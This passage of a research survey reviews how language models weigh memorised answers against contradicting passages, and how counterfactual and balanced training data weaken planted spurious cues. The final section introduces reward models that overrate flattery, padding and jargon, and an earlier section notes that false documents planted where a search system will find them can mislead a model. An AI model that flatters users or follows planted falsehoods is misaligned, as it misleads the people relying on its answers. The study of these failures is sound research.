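The program replaces each answer that is a person, place, organisation, date or number with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. Annotators judged 84% of these replacements grammatical, compared with 98% for unaltered passages. The part of the passage they chose as the answer matched the intended one 82% of the time, compared with 91% for unaltered passages, so the edits are usable but noisy.

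### Reliance on memory grew with size

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. For each model, they took the questions it answered correctly from the original passage and replaced the answer in the passage with a substitute. Their memorisation ratio is the share of original answers among all responses that gave either the original or the substitute. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest.

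Some of these memories came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In one of the T5 models, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, and only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. But the ratio on the second group rose in the largest models, as it would if those models were recalling facts from pretraining.

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, give clearer evidence about pretraining. They tested T5 models with about 3 billion and 11 billion parameters and Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion. They used only questions that all five models could answer from memory before fine-tuning, and paired each question with a passage altered to support a different answer. Larger models ignored these passages more often, both before and after ordinary fine-tuning on question answering.

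After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger T5 model gave the altered answer 37% of the time, and the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did so 15% of the time. The largest PaLM's rate must have been about 4% or lower, because Li and colleagues later raised it 24-fold and it can't exceed 100%. The two PaLM models belong to the same family, but T5 differs from them in design as well as size.

Models without any fine-tuning show the same trend at smaller sizes. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) placed a false sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before an unfinished statement about the same fact. They measured how much the sentence raised the model's raw score, or logit, for the false word. Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, the increase fell from 9.69 in the smallest (111 million parameters) to 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). The Pythia family followed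 the same pattern. Kukreja and colleagues count this as an improvement because the larger models better resist misinformation, but it is a fault in a system that has to answer from its documents.

Larger models were less responsive to sentences that conflicted with facts they had learned, but they did not copy less in general. When the text before the statement was a random word, such as "Calculator", the increase in that word's score grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97.

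*When Less is More* (2026) reports something similar in a less closely related task, where one model compresses a text and another reconstructs it. With texts compressed 16-fold, answers to questions about deliberately altered facts matched the altered text 82% of the time with a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the compressor, and 65% with a 90-billion-parameter one. A typical error turned a white strawberry into a red one. The trend was not uniform, since the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 78%.

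### Why memory differs from a quirk of the dataset

In Kaushik and colleagues' linear analysis, which holds the spurious feature fixed, a model that reads the decisive feature more accurately puts less weight on the spurious one. Negation words fit that assumption because small and large encoders spot them equally easily, so better pretraining mostly improves how well the model reads the decisive feature. When the spurious cue is a remembered answer, pretraining improves the cue as well. A larger model reads the passage better, but it has also memorized the answers to more questions, so the cue is available more often and is more often correct. Scale could therefore increase or decrease reliance on memory, depending on whether memory or reading improves faster.

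Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model rely more on memory. Many training sets pair each question with whatever passage a search system returned, and some of those passages do not contain the answer. Suppose the question asks which band Roger Waters and David Gilmour played in, the passage covers only Waters's childhood, and the label is "Pink Floyd". A small model that doesn't know the answer can learn little from this example, but a large model can answer correctly by ignoring the passage, and training then reinforces that behaviour.

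Two experiments support this explanation. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages that their search system ranked progressively lower, and the memorisation ratio rose as relevance fell. Li and colleagues removed unsuitable passages from the training data without adding any counterfactuals. In the cleanest version, which left out one noisy dataset, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gave the altered answer 52% of the time, up from 15%, and the larger T5 went from 37% to 69%. Much of the reliance on memory thus came from unsuitable passages in the fine-tuning data, and developers can reduce it by removing them.

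How often models fall back on memory also depends on how many passages they read. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models that read many retrieved passages at once seldom did so, although 2% to 15% of their answers still came from memory when every passage had been altered. Most of these experiments use a single passage, so they probably overstate the problem for systems that retrieve dozens.

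### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues added altered passages equal to a quarter of the original training set. On questions whose answers had appeared in the training data, the memorisation ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unaltered passages also rose where memory was least useful, from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, presumably because the model no longer answered them from memory. The study had no baseline trained on the same amount of data, but a quarter more ordinary data would hardly have reduced memorisation this much.

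The effect was also large in an 11-billion-parameter T5. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model on 85,540 questions from Natural Questions, each with a passage known to contain the answer, and then added 30,653 altered versions. They tested it on 1,365 questions, each with both the original and the altered passage.

| Training data for T5-11B | Original passages, accuracy in % | Altered passages, accuracy in % |
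|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 79.3 | 66.8 |
| With altered passages | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| With unanswerable examples | 80.8 | 69.3 |
| With both | 78.3 | 85.0 |

Altered passages reduced the gap between the two tests from 12.5 points to about one. The unanswerable examples, which paired a question with an empty or unrelated passage and the label "unanswerable", did little alone but added another five points when combined with the altered passages. The last row is slightly suspicious because the model did better on the altered passages than on the originals. A substituted name often looks out of place, so the model may have learned to pick out the word that does not fit.

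Li and colleagues called their method knowledge-aware fine-tuning. They used a T5 model to generate a plausible wrong answer to each question, then substituted it for the right answer in the passage. In a passage about the end of the Warsaw Pact, for example, they changed the location of the final meeting from Hungary to Russia. They also added irrelevant passages, which they labeled with the answer that the model being fine-tuned had given from memory before training. They wanted the fine-tuned model to prioritize a relevant passage over its memory, and its memory over an irrelevant passage.

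With this training, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM gave the altered answer 24 times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning, and it did about as well on unaltered passages. Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the counterfactuals. Of the fine-tuning methods compared, only theirs consistently made models follow altered passages more often than before fine-tuning. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on 20 question-answering datasets, did much worse than the T5 model of similar size that they had trained, so more ordinary data did not substitute for their method.

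Training on false passages taught the largest PaLM to use the passage it was given without teaching it the false claims. Li and colleagues checked this by asking the training questions again without a passage. The model gave the invented answer to 0.7% of them, compared with 0.6% before training.

The 24-fold figure overstates the method's advantage over a sensible alternative. The starting rate was close to zero because the baseline used noisy data, and cleaning that data alone more than tripled the rate for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Even so, counterfactuals had more room to help models that relied more strongly on their memory, and the largest model relied on it most.

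### Counterfactual passages from a model's mistakes

Swapping a name or date can leave a passage inconsistent, for example by changing a date of birth but not the age at death. Köksal, Aksitov and Chang (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models*, avoided this by collecting passages in which a language model had made factual errors without being asked to. They gave Google's PaLM 2-L questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and asked it to write a document containing the answer and then state the answer. They did this 24 times per question and got an average of about three different answers.

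For a question about the author of *Lace* and several other novels, the model wrote a coherent biography that credits the books to Judy Blume instead of Shirley Conran. The mistake probably arose because both women wrote a book called *Tiger Eyes*.

Köksal and colleagues then removed everything that was not a usable counterfactual:

- More than 30% of the generated answers matched the correct one exactly.
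- PaLM 2-L compared the remaining answers with the correct ones and rejected over 45% as the same answer in other words, such as "Plutos" for "Plutus".
- In a further check, PaLM 2-L rejected more than half of what was left because the document did not support the answer.

CF-TriviaQA keeps only the best-supported document for each question, which leaves 19,327 examples. Some of its answers are true, either because the question has several correct answers or because the correct answer changed after TriviaQA came out. These answers still contradict the ones in TriviaQA, so they serve the same purpose.

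Köksal and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on either CF-TriviaQA or the original TriviaQA, which is about four times as large. They tested the models on six other question-answering datasets, using an F1 score that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. At every size, the models trained on counterfactuals scored higher, by 4.5% to 8.0% of the baseline score. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on counterfactuals also scored higher than the 11-billion-parameter model trained on TriviaQA.

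Relative gains of 4.5% to 8.0% could still decline somewhat with model size, but a relative gain can fall without the benefit shrinking much. Suppose the smallest model improved by 8.0% from a score of 40 and the largest by 4.5% from 65, where both starting scores are invented. The gains would be 3.2 and 2.9 points, and the smallest model would recover 5% of the points it was missing, compared with 8% for the largest. This differs from the pattern on film reviews, where the best encoders gained close to zero.

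An experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model separates the effect of counterfactual answers from that of using text written by PaLM 2-L. The control set was built the same way, but with documents that had correct answers. About 10,000 of its questions also appear in CF-TriviaQA, and Köksal and colleagues added about 9,000 others to make the sets equal in size.

| F1 score of T5-3B | TriviaQA | Model-written, correct answers | Model-written, counterfactual answers |
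|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.6 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Natural Questions | 66.5 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| HotpotQA (several steps) | 69.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 63.4 | 70.2 | 69.5 |
| AQA (adversarial) | 42.1 | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous) | 53.2 | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| Average of the six | 62.4 | 63.6 | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA itself | 85.2 | 83.3 | 81.7 |

Of the 3.3-point average gain, 1.2 points came with the switch to model-written documents and 2.1 with the counterfactual answers. On biomedical questions, the counterfactuals added nothing, and the whole gain came from PaLM 2-L's text. This comparison is a better control than most of the experiments with small classifiers had, including those that trained small question-answering models on generated counterfactuals. It is imperfect because about half of the questions differ between the two sets, and questions that PaLM 2-L tends to get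 wrong are probably harder. Köksal and colleagues also ran the comparison at only one model size, so it is unknown how much the counterfactual answers contributed in the other models.

The quality of the model that wrote the documents seems to have mattered little. When a smaller version of PaLM 2 wrote them and the larger one still filtered them, the average was 66.0. The smaller model also made more mistakes, which was an advantage here because it produced 31,000 usable counterfactuals.

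However, the score on TriviaQA itself fell by 3.5 points. Training on both datasets together avoided this drop, and the model scored 85.3 on TriviaQA and 65.3 on the others. This fits the earlier results in which ordinary examples protected a model from the side effects of narrow edits.

All seven tests use ordinary passages that support the true answer. What the models remember usually agrees with these passages, so the scores show that the models read better but don't show that they stopped relying on memory. The evidence that they stopped comes from the altered passages in the other three experiments, and only Li and colleagues tested models above 11 billion parameters this way.

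### When the passage is wrong

Whether a remembered answer is a spurious cue depends on the task. Unlike a negation word, which is never a good reason to answer "contradiction", a remembered answer is often right and may be more reliable than the passage. If someone plants a false document where a search system will find it, a model that answers from memory will give the better answer. Following altered passages more often is therefore an improvement only on tasks where the answer should come from the passage even when it conflicts with memory.

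Longpre and colleagues also tried absurd substitutions, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations at the gates of heaven. When a word or name replaced a number or date, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They suggest that memory may give models some accidental protection against misinformation. Training on altered passages would probably weaken that protection.

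None of these methods teaches a model to recognise a false passage, though the irrelevant passages that Li and colleagues added do teach it to recognise when a passage contains no answer. After fine-tuning with these passages, the largest PaLM avoided drawing answers from irrelevant passages six times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports less success in a simplified setting, where fine-tuning taught a model to use facts from its context but not to ignore facts irrelevant to the question.

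Neeman and colleagues trained T5 to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, so that a user can see when they conflict. On altered passages, the model trained on both counterfactual and unanswerable examples gave the same answer twice only 18% of the time, compared with 92% when the unanswerable examples were left out. The model trained on both was 84.9% accurate on altered passages, almost the same as the version that gives a single answer. It still remembered facts from before, but they no longer determined the answer that was supposed to come from the passage.

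### What models from 2025 and 2026 do

More recent models follow a contradicting passage far more readily than PaLM did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five instruction-tuned models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. In the first version, a false statement came before each question. In the second, the model answered without the statement, then saw it in the next message, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The third version used 100 of the questions and included an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

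| False answer given, in % | Statement alone | After the model had answered | The same, famous facts only | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 54 | 51 |

The first column suggests that the three commercial models already relied so little on memory that counterfactual training could hardly reduce it further. However, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without help, so they often had no correct memory to override. This does not explain GPT-5.5's result, because in a variant that restated the model's earlier answer within a single message, it gave the false answer 98% of the time whether its earlier answer had been right or wrong.

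The second and third columns show that memory still had an effect. Once they had committed to an answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the false answer about 95% of the time for obscure facts but only 71% or 72% of the time for famous ones. Consistency with an earlier message could explain why the rates fell overall, but not why they fell most for famous facts. For these two models, the usual test with a single passage had hidden the effect of memory. DeepSeek's low figures are harder to interpret because a quarter of its replies in that version gave neither answer.

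Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found that GPT-5.2 relied more on memory. They first recorded six models' answers to factual questions, keeping only the answers that stayed the same when they rephrased the question. They then wrote passages that contradicted those answers, some plausible and some absurd. One absurd passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. The models had to choose among four answers using only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its original answers. This was the largest drop among the six models, although the other five were open models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

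With a similar instruction to use only the document, all five models Jeripity Venkata tested gave the false answer almost every time. The two results are compatible if resistance depends on how strongly a model favors the remembered answer and how absurd the passage is. Sun and colleagues chose answers the models strongly favored and wrote absurd passages to contradict them, while Jeripity Venkata mostly swapped one director or author for another. The four-way choice may also have mattered, because it included the remembered answer as an option.

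GPT-5.2 also made the opposite mistake. When Sun and colleagues told it to use its own knowledge and ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The model therefore has trouble choosing between its memory and the passage as instructed. Training it on more altered passages would help where it wrongly relies on memory, but might well make it worse at ignoring a passage when told to.

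Neither group trained its models on counterfactuals, so it is unknown how much augmentation would help models of this generation. It is also unclear whether the developers had already trained them on altered passages. For a single plausible passage, the gain could hardly be large, since an instruction to use only the document already brings the rate close to 100%. There is more room for improvement with famous facts, absurd claims and conversations in which the model has already given an answer.

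Developers who fine-tune a model may bring the problem back. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites work by Goyal and colleagues showing that fine-tuning on examples a model can answer without the context increases its reliance on memory. To prevent this, the 2025 team trained its model on ConFiQA, a dataset of mostly passages that contradict what models have learned.

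## Cues planted in the training data and prompts of larger models

Most of the cues in the earlier experiments were already in the data, so researchers could only estimate how strongly each one correlated with a label. They have more control when they plant the cue themselves. They pick a feature that has no bearing on the answer, pair it with one label in the training examples or prompt, and usually reverse the pairing in the test. A model that relied on the cue then loses accuracy, and researchers can compare the drop across model sizes. Models with billions of parameters generally lose less than BERT, but among these larger models size doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy a model loses, and some cues mislead only models large enough to detect them.

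### Seven cues in reviews and short messages

In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted seven cues in three datasets. For the simplest one, they deleted the word "honestly" from Yelp reviews and put it back at rates that rose with the star rating. It appeared in none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star, 50% of the three-star, 75% of the four-star and all of the five-star reviews. The ordinary test used the same rates. In the reversed test, the word appeared in every one-star review and no five-star review.

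A model that relied only on this cue, answering "five stars" whenever the word appeared and "one star" otherwise, would score 40% on the ordinary test and 0% on the reversed test.

Four other cues followed the same scheme in Yelp reviews and in short texts labelled with one of four emotions:

- one of 15 phrases that mean roughly "honestly"
- an opening sentence that names either a country or a city
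- a formal or a casual style
- the style of Shakespeare or of Hemingway

Llama-2-70B rewrote the texts in the different styles. The last two cues were in beer reviews, where the task was to rate the beer's mouthfeel. Zhou and colleagues attached a passage about another aspect of the beer to each review. In one version, the passage's topic (aroma or appearance) correlated with the mouthfeel rating. In the other, the passage was always about aroma, and the aroma rating matched the mouthfeel rating.

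They then fine-tuned BERT and three of Meta's open Llama models. For each model, the table shows the drop from the ordinary test to the reversed one in macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores.

| Drop in points | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Country or city, Yelp | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual, Yelp | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
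| Author's style, Yelp | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| "Honestly", emotions | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Country or city, emotions | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Author's style, emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Aroma rating, beer | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 32.7 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 15.2 |

The Llama models' scores fell less than BERT's in 33 of 36 comparisons, but the models still used the cues. Llama-2-13B did worse than Llama-2-7B with all five Yelp cues. With the formal or casual style, for example, its score fell from 51.7 to 41.7, while the smaller model's fell from 64.8 to 61.8. On the emotions data, the larger model's score fell less with three of the five cues.

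The comparison between the two Llama-2 models is unreliable. Without the 56-point drop for "honestly", their average losses are nearly the same, at 12.8 and 12.0 points. Llama-2-13B also scored below BERT on the ordinary Yelp test with formal and casual styles, which suggests that its fine-tuning went badly. On the ordinary test with "honestly", Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 71.9% but a macro F1 of 51.4. The five ratings are equally common in that test, so the two figures should be close, as they are for BERT (63.4% and 62.5). The gap could come from counting answers outside the five ratings as extra labels, in which case the Llama scores partly reflect how well each model kept to the answer format.

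Zhou and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B's better pretraining helps it capture subtle features, including misleading ones. Its large drop with the aroma rating seems to fit this explanation. However, a model that exploits a cue well should also do well on the ordinary test, where the cue helps, and Llama-3-8B scored only 66.7 there, compared with 79.7 for Llama-2-7B and 90.5 for BERT.

### Weakening the cue during training

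Zhou and colleagues also trained models on data with a weaker cue and left the tests unchanged, which resembles counterfactual augmentation. At 60% strength, 40% of the five-star reviews lack the word "honestly". These reviews are counterexamples to the cue, and the training set stays the same size.

| Accuracy on the reversed test, in % | Full-strength cue | Cue at 60% strength | Gain in points |
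|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 36.4 | 58.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, Yelp | 67.3 | 69.5 | 2.2 |
| BERT, emotions | 20.3 | 81.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, emotions | 37.9 | 71.6 | 33.7 |

Llama-2-7B gained little on Yelp, where it had already mostly ignored the word. It gained 34 points on the emotion dataset, where it had relied heavily on the word, though its results there varied by about ten points between runs. It may have relied on the cue there because the emotion training set has only 1,619 examples, compared with 9,500 for Yelp. As in Tu and colleagues' removal experiment, a minority of cue-breaking examples made a large difference. Llama-2-7B is about 60 times the size of BERT, but it still needed these examples on one of the two datasets.

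### Cues in the answers used for post-training

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* examines cues planted in the answers that a model learns to give. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters by three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad rather than pairs.

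The researchers planted nine patterns, each in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one, the preferred answers to questions about a passage always contained a date and the rejected ones never did. In another, the answer to every arithmetic problem was between 1 and 5. The tests covered a wider range of ordinary tasks but did not reverse the pattern, so a model could learn to add dates, for example, without losing accuracy. The study also had no training set entirely free of the pattern.

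Most patterns made little difference. For example, after DPO on arithmetic answers that always contained certain common words, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.0% when the pattern affected 10% of the data and 86.8% when it affected 90%. Two of the instruction-following tasks were so hard that most models scored close to zero. The clearest harm came from a training set in which the preferred answer to a question about a passage was "no answer".

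| Accuracy in %, with 10% and then 90% of the data affected | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2 → 12.2 | 48.2 → 13.3 | 47.2 → 7.0 |
| DPO | 26.7 → 26.9 | 31.3 → 25.0 | 34.8 → 33.3 |
| KTO | 28.2 → 21.9 | 29.7 → 6.9 | 34.1 → 31.2 |

The largest model lost the most under supervised fine-tuning, about 40 points, but no more than three points under the other two methods. The paper suggests that larger models may be more robust overall but calls the evidence inconclusive. The evidence does seem inconclusive, since the three sizes rank differently depending on the training method.

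The models trained with DPO and KTO may have been less affected by the pattern simply because training changed them less. Supervised fine-tuning used three passes through the data and a learning rate four to seven times as high as those of DPO and KTO, which used a single pass.

### Cues in the worked examples of a prompt

A generative model can also pick up a cue from its prompt, without any training. The prompt often contains a few worked examples, each with an input and the right answer, followed by a new input. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) put a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." at the end of every worked example with a particular label. They then added the same text to test inputs with a different label.

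They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, an open model series from Meta, with four worked examples per prompt. They concluded that larger models are more likely to use the cue. The smaller GPT-2 model is weak evidence for this because it scored close to 50% even without a cue, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The table averages the OPT results over three sets of reviews and one of offensive posts.

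| OPT model | Accuracy without the cue, in % | Drop with the word, in points | Drop with the sentence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| 13 billion | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

When the cue was a sentence, model size made almost no difference. On one set of product reviews the trend reversed, and the largest model's score fell 35 points while the others fell 49 to 59. When the cue was a word, it misled the largest model about twice as much as the others, but the effect did not grow steadily with size among the smaller models.

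Another of their tasks had the opposite result. The models had to copy the director's name from a question about a film. In the worked examples, a marker appeared on both sides of the director's name, but in the test it appeared around an actor's name. When the marker was a word, performance dropped by 15.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 6.6 for the largest.

Tang and colleagues also found that one marked example among eight was enough to mislead the models. Choosing worked examples that gave high accuracy on ordinary inputs did not help, although the drop in accuracy shrank as the number of examples grew. When they put the cue in the worked examples but not in the test inputs, accuracy changed by less than five points, so the added text had not simply confused the models.

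### Bets judged by their outcome

Hindsight Neglect is the best-known case of a larger model doing worse because of the worked examples in its prompt. It was one of 11 winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest in *Inverse Scaling*. The task's prompt describes ten bets and correctly states whether taking each one was a good decision, meaning that the bet had a positive expected value.

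In all ten bets, the outcome matches the expected value, so people win the good bets and lose the bad ones. The final bet breaks this pattern. In one example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. The expected value is a loss of $46.70, so the right answer is still "no". A model that has learned to look only at the outcome will answer "yes".

Small models scored around 50%, apparently because they could neither work out the expected value nor pick up the pattern. Larger models from several developers scored below chance. Accuracy dropped across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5.

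GPT-4 scored 100%, reversing the decline. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had already found a similar recovery in PaLM. Its accuracy was 46.7% with 1 billion parameters, 20.0% with 8 billion, 44.8% with 62 billion and 88.3% with 540 billion. When the prompt included an example of step-by-step reasoning, the three larger models scored 56.5%, 90.8% and 97.1%.

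Wei and colleagues speculate that the task contains an easier distractor task, telling whether the bet paid off. They suggest that medium-sized models can do only the distractor, while the largest can ignore it and do what the question asks. They did not test the two abilities separately.

### Training on balanced data

None of these experiments added counterfactuals to the training data. In the closest work, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data with a planted cue and on balanced data of the same size.

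In one task, the model judges whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The cue is the user's opinion, given in a sentence at the end. With the cue at 95%, the sentence "I think this solution is incorrect" follows 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. The other solutions come with the opposite opinion or a statement that the user is unsure. In the second task, the model tells attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. Men make up 95% of the attorneys and women make up 95% of the paralegals, and the test swaps these rates.

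In the balanced data, the cue is equally common under both labels. The biography dataset had too few male paralegals for this, so Claude Opus changed only the gender in some biographies. These edits preserve the label, and the edited biographies must make up at least a third of the paralegals in the balanced set. The researchers edited the same number of attorney biographies so that signs of editing would not reveal the label.

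The scores below are averages over the six models on the reversed test. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Ranking score in % | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.3 | 76.2 |
| Fine-tuned with the cue at 95% | 7.7 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 79.1 | 94.5 |
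| Cue at 95%, predictions averaged over edits | 67.6 | 94.5 |

After training with the cue, the models graded only 6% of the maths solutions correctly. A rule that used only the user's opinion would have got 5% right, so the models were grading almost entirely by that opinion. Balanced data raised the ranking score by 71 points on maths and 57 on occupations.

The first row of the table shows that, before any fine-tuning, the models already followed the user's opinion on maths so closely that they scored 11%. Balanced training overcame this existing tendency as well as preventing a new one.

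The last row shows the method proposed by Matton and colleagues, which leaves the trained model unchanged. An editor makes one version of each test input for every value of the cue, and the system averages the model's predictions over these versions, so its answer no longer depends on which opinion or gender the input had. On occupations, this worked as well as balanced training, but on maths it was 12 points worse, probably because models that could rely on the user's opinion in training had learned less about checking solutions. The method also requires a user to know the cue in advance and to run the model several times per input.

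These scores are averages, so they cannot show whether the gain from balanced data changed between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. No known study adds counterfactuals to data with a planted cue and reports the gain separately for several model sizes, though one may exist. Separate scores for each of Matton and colleagues' six models would be a good start.

### Whether using a planted cue is a mistake

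If a cue perfectly predicts a label in the training data, a model can fit the data equally well by reading the text or by looking for the cue. One could therefore fairly object that a model that follows the cue has made no error. McKenzie and colleagues accept the premise of this objection, because a few worked examples are always compatible with more than one task.

The objection is strongest for prompts like those in Tang and colleagues' experiments and in Hindsight Neglect, where the cue matches the answer in every worked example. Even there, the wording of the question also indicates what the task is. The question in Hindsight Neglect is whether someone made the right decision, and crowdworkers agreed with the intended answer on every question in a sample. A model that understands the wording can use it to choose the intended rule over the cue.

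Most fine-tuning datasets with planted cues contain examples that break the cue, so the two rules do not fit equally well. But a good learner would still use an imperfect cue. Matton and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the ideal predictor for the training data computes the log-odds of a label by adding a constant that depends on the cue to the log-odds given by the text alone.

If the cue matches the label 95% of the time, this constant multiplies or divides the odds by 19. Suppose the text alone makes a solution 90% likely to be correct, or odds of 9 to 1. If the user calls it incorrect, the odds become 9 to 19, and the ideal predictor's estimate falls to 32%. That is the best possible estimate for data like the training data, but it will often be wrong when the pairing of cue and label reverses.

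The drop on a reversed test therefore measures how much worse a model performs when the cue stops holding, and it need not reflect faulty learning. This strengthens the case for counterfactuals. If the training data don't establish which rule people want, a larger model cannot infer it from those data alone, but edited examples can show which rule is intended. A model can do without them only if the wording of the task or its own pretraining already favors the right rule.

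### Better reading and better detection of cues

By the same arithmetic, a larger model could lose less accuracy while relying on the cue just as much. Suppose it evaluates solutions better and, from the text alone, assigns a 99% probability that a correct solution is correct. The user's opinion cuts the odds from 99:1 to 99:19, a probability of 84%, so the model still answers correctly. The smaller model, which started at 90%, answers incorrectly even though the cue changed its odds by the same factor. The larger model's better score would then reflect masking, not removal. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues compare the shift in predicted probabilities across model sizes, so the smaller drops in their results could reflect either.

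Better pretraining can also make the real feature easier to use relative to the cue. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using photographs of birds, where the type of bird correlates with a land or water background. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on the internal representations of two pretrained image models. With ResNet-50, from 2016, the classifiers identified the bird type with 85% accuracy and the background with 81%. With DINOv2, from 2023, the figures were 95% and 65%. When the researchers added an artificial signal that made the background perfectly readable, models trained in the usual way became much less robust.

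Larger models are also better at detecting cues. The best evidence is Hindsight Neglect, on which the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did far worse than the 1-billion one because it had picked up a pattern that the smaller model missed. OPT's results are weakly consistent with this. All four sizes responded about equally to an added sentence, which is hard to overlook, but the largest responded most to a single word.

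Which effect is stronger probably depends on how obvious the cue is. Even a small model can detect the word "honestly", so making the model larger mostly helps it read the rest of the review. A link between the outcomes of ten bets and the answers is harder for a small model to notice. For cues like this, performance should fall and then rise as models grow, and cue-breaking examples should help most at intermediate sizes.

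Wei and colleagues' results contain a small test of this. In one version of Hindsight Neglect, they put a solved item before the question. It had ten bets that fit the pattern and an eleventh, with its correct answer, that broke it. Adding this example raised accuracy from 20.0% to 21.3% for the 8-billion-parameter PaLM and from 44.8% to 62.5% for the 62-billion one, but accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.1% for the 540-billion one. A second version, with the same solved item before every question, gave similar results. This is only a hint about augmentation, because the example was in a prompt and not in training data, and the solved item also doubled the number of bets that fit the pattern. Still, the medium-sized model gained the most, and comparing only the two largest models would have suggested that the benefit disappears with scale.

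## Counterfactual pairs for reward models, judges and chat models

Researchers working on large chat models mostly use counterfactual pairs to reduce habits that carry over across tasks, such as flattering the user or padding an answer. Some of these habits come from the reward model, which scores a chat model's answers during training. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between answers, so it can learn to reward length or flattery if the preferred answers tend to be long or flattering.

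Counterfactual training weakened the targeted cue in most of these experiments. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the share of errors it removed did not clearly fall with size. However, it often made models ignore good hints as well as bad ones, and moving a hint to another part of the prompt could restore its influence.

### Five cues that reward models overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five cues: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each cue, the researchers collected 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to strengthen the cue, then rewrote that version to remove it. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic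 homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original, so that any other traces of rewriting would appear in both.

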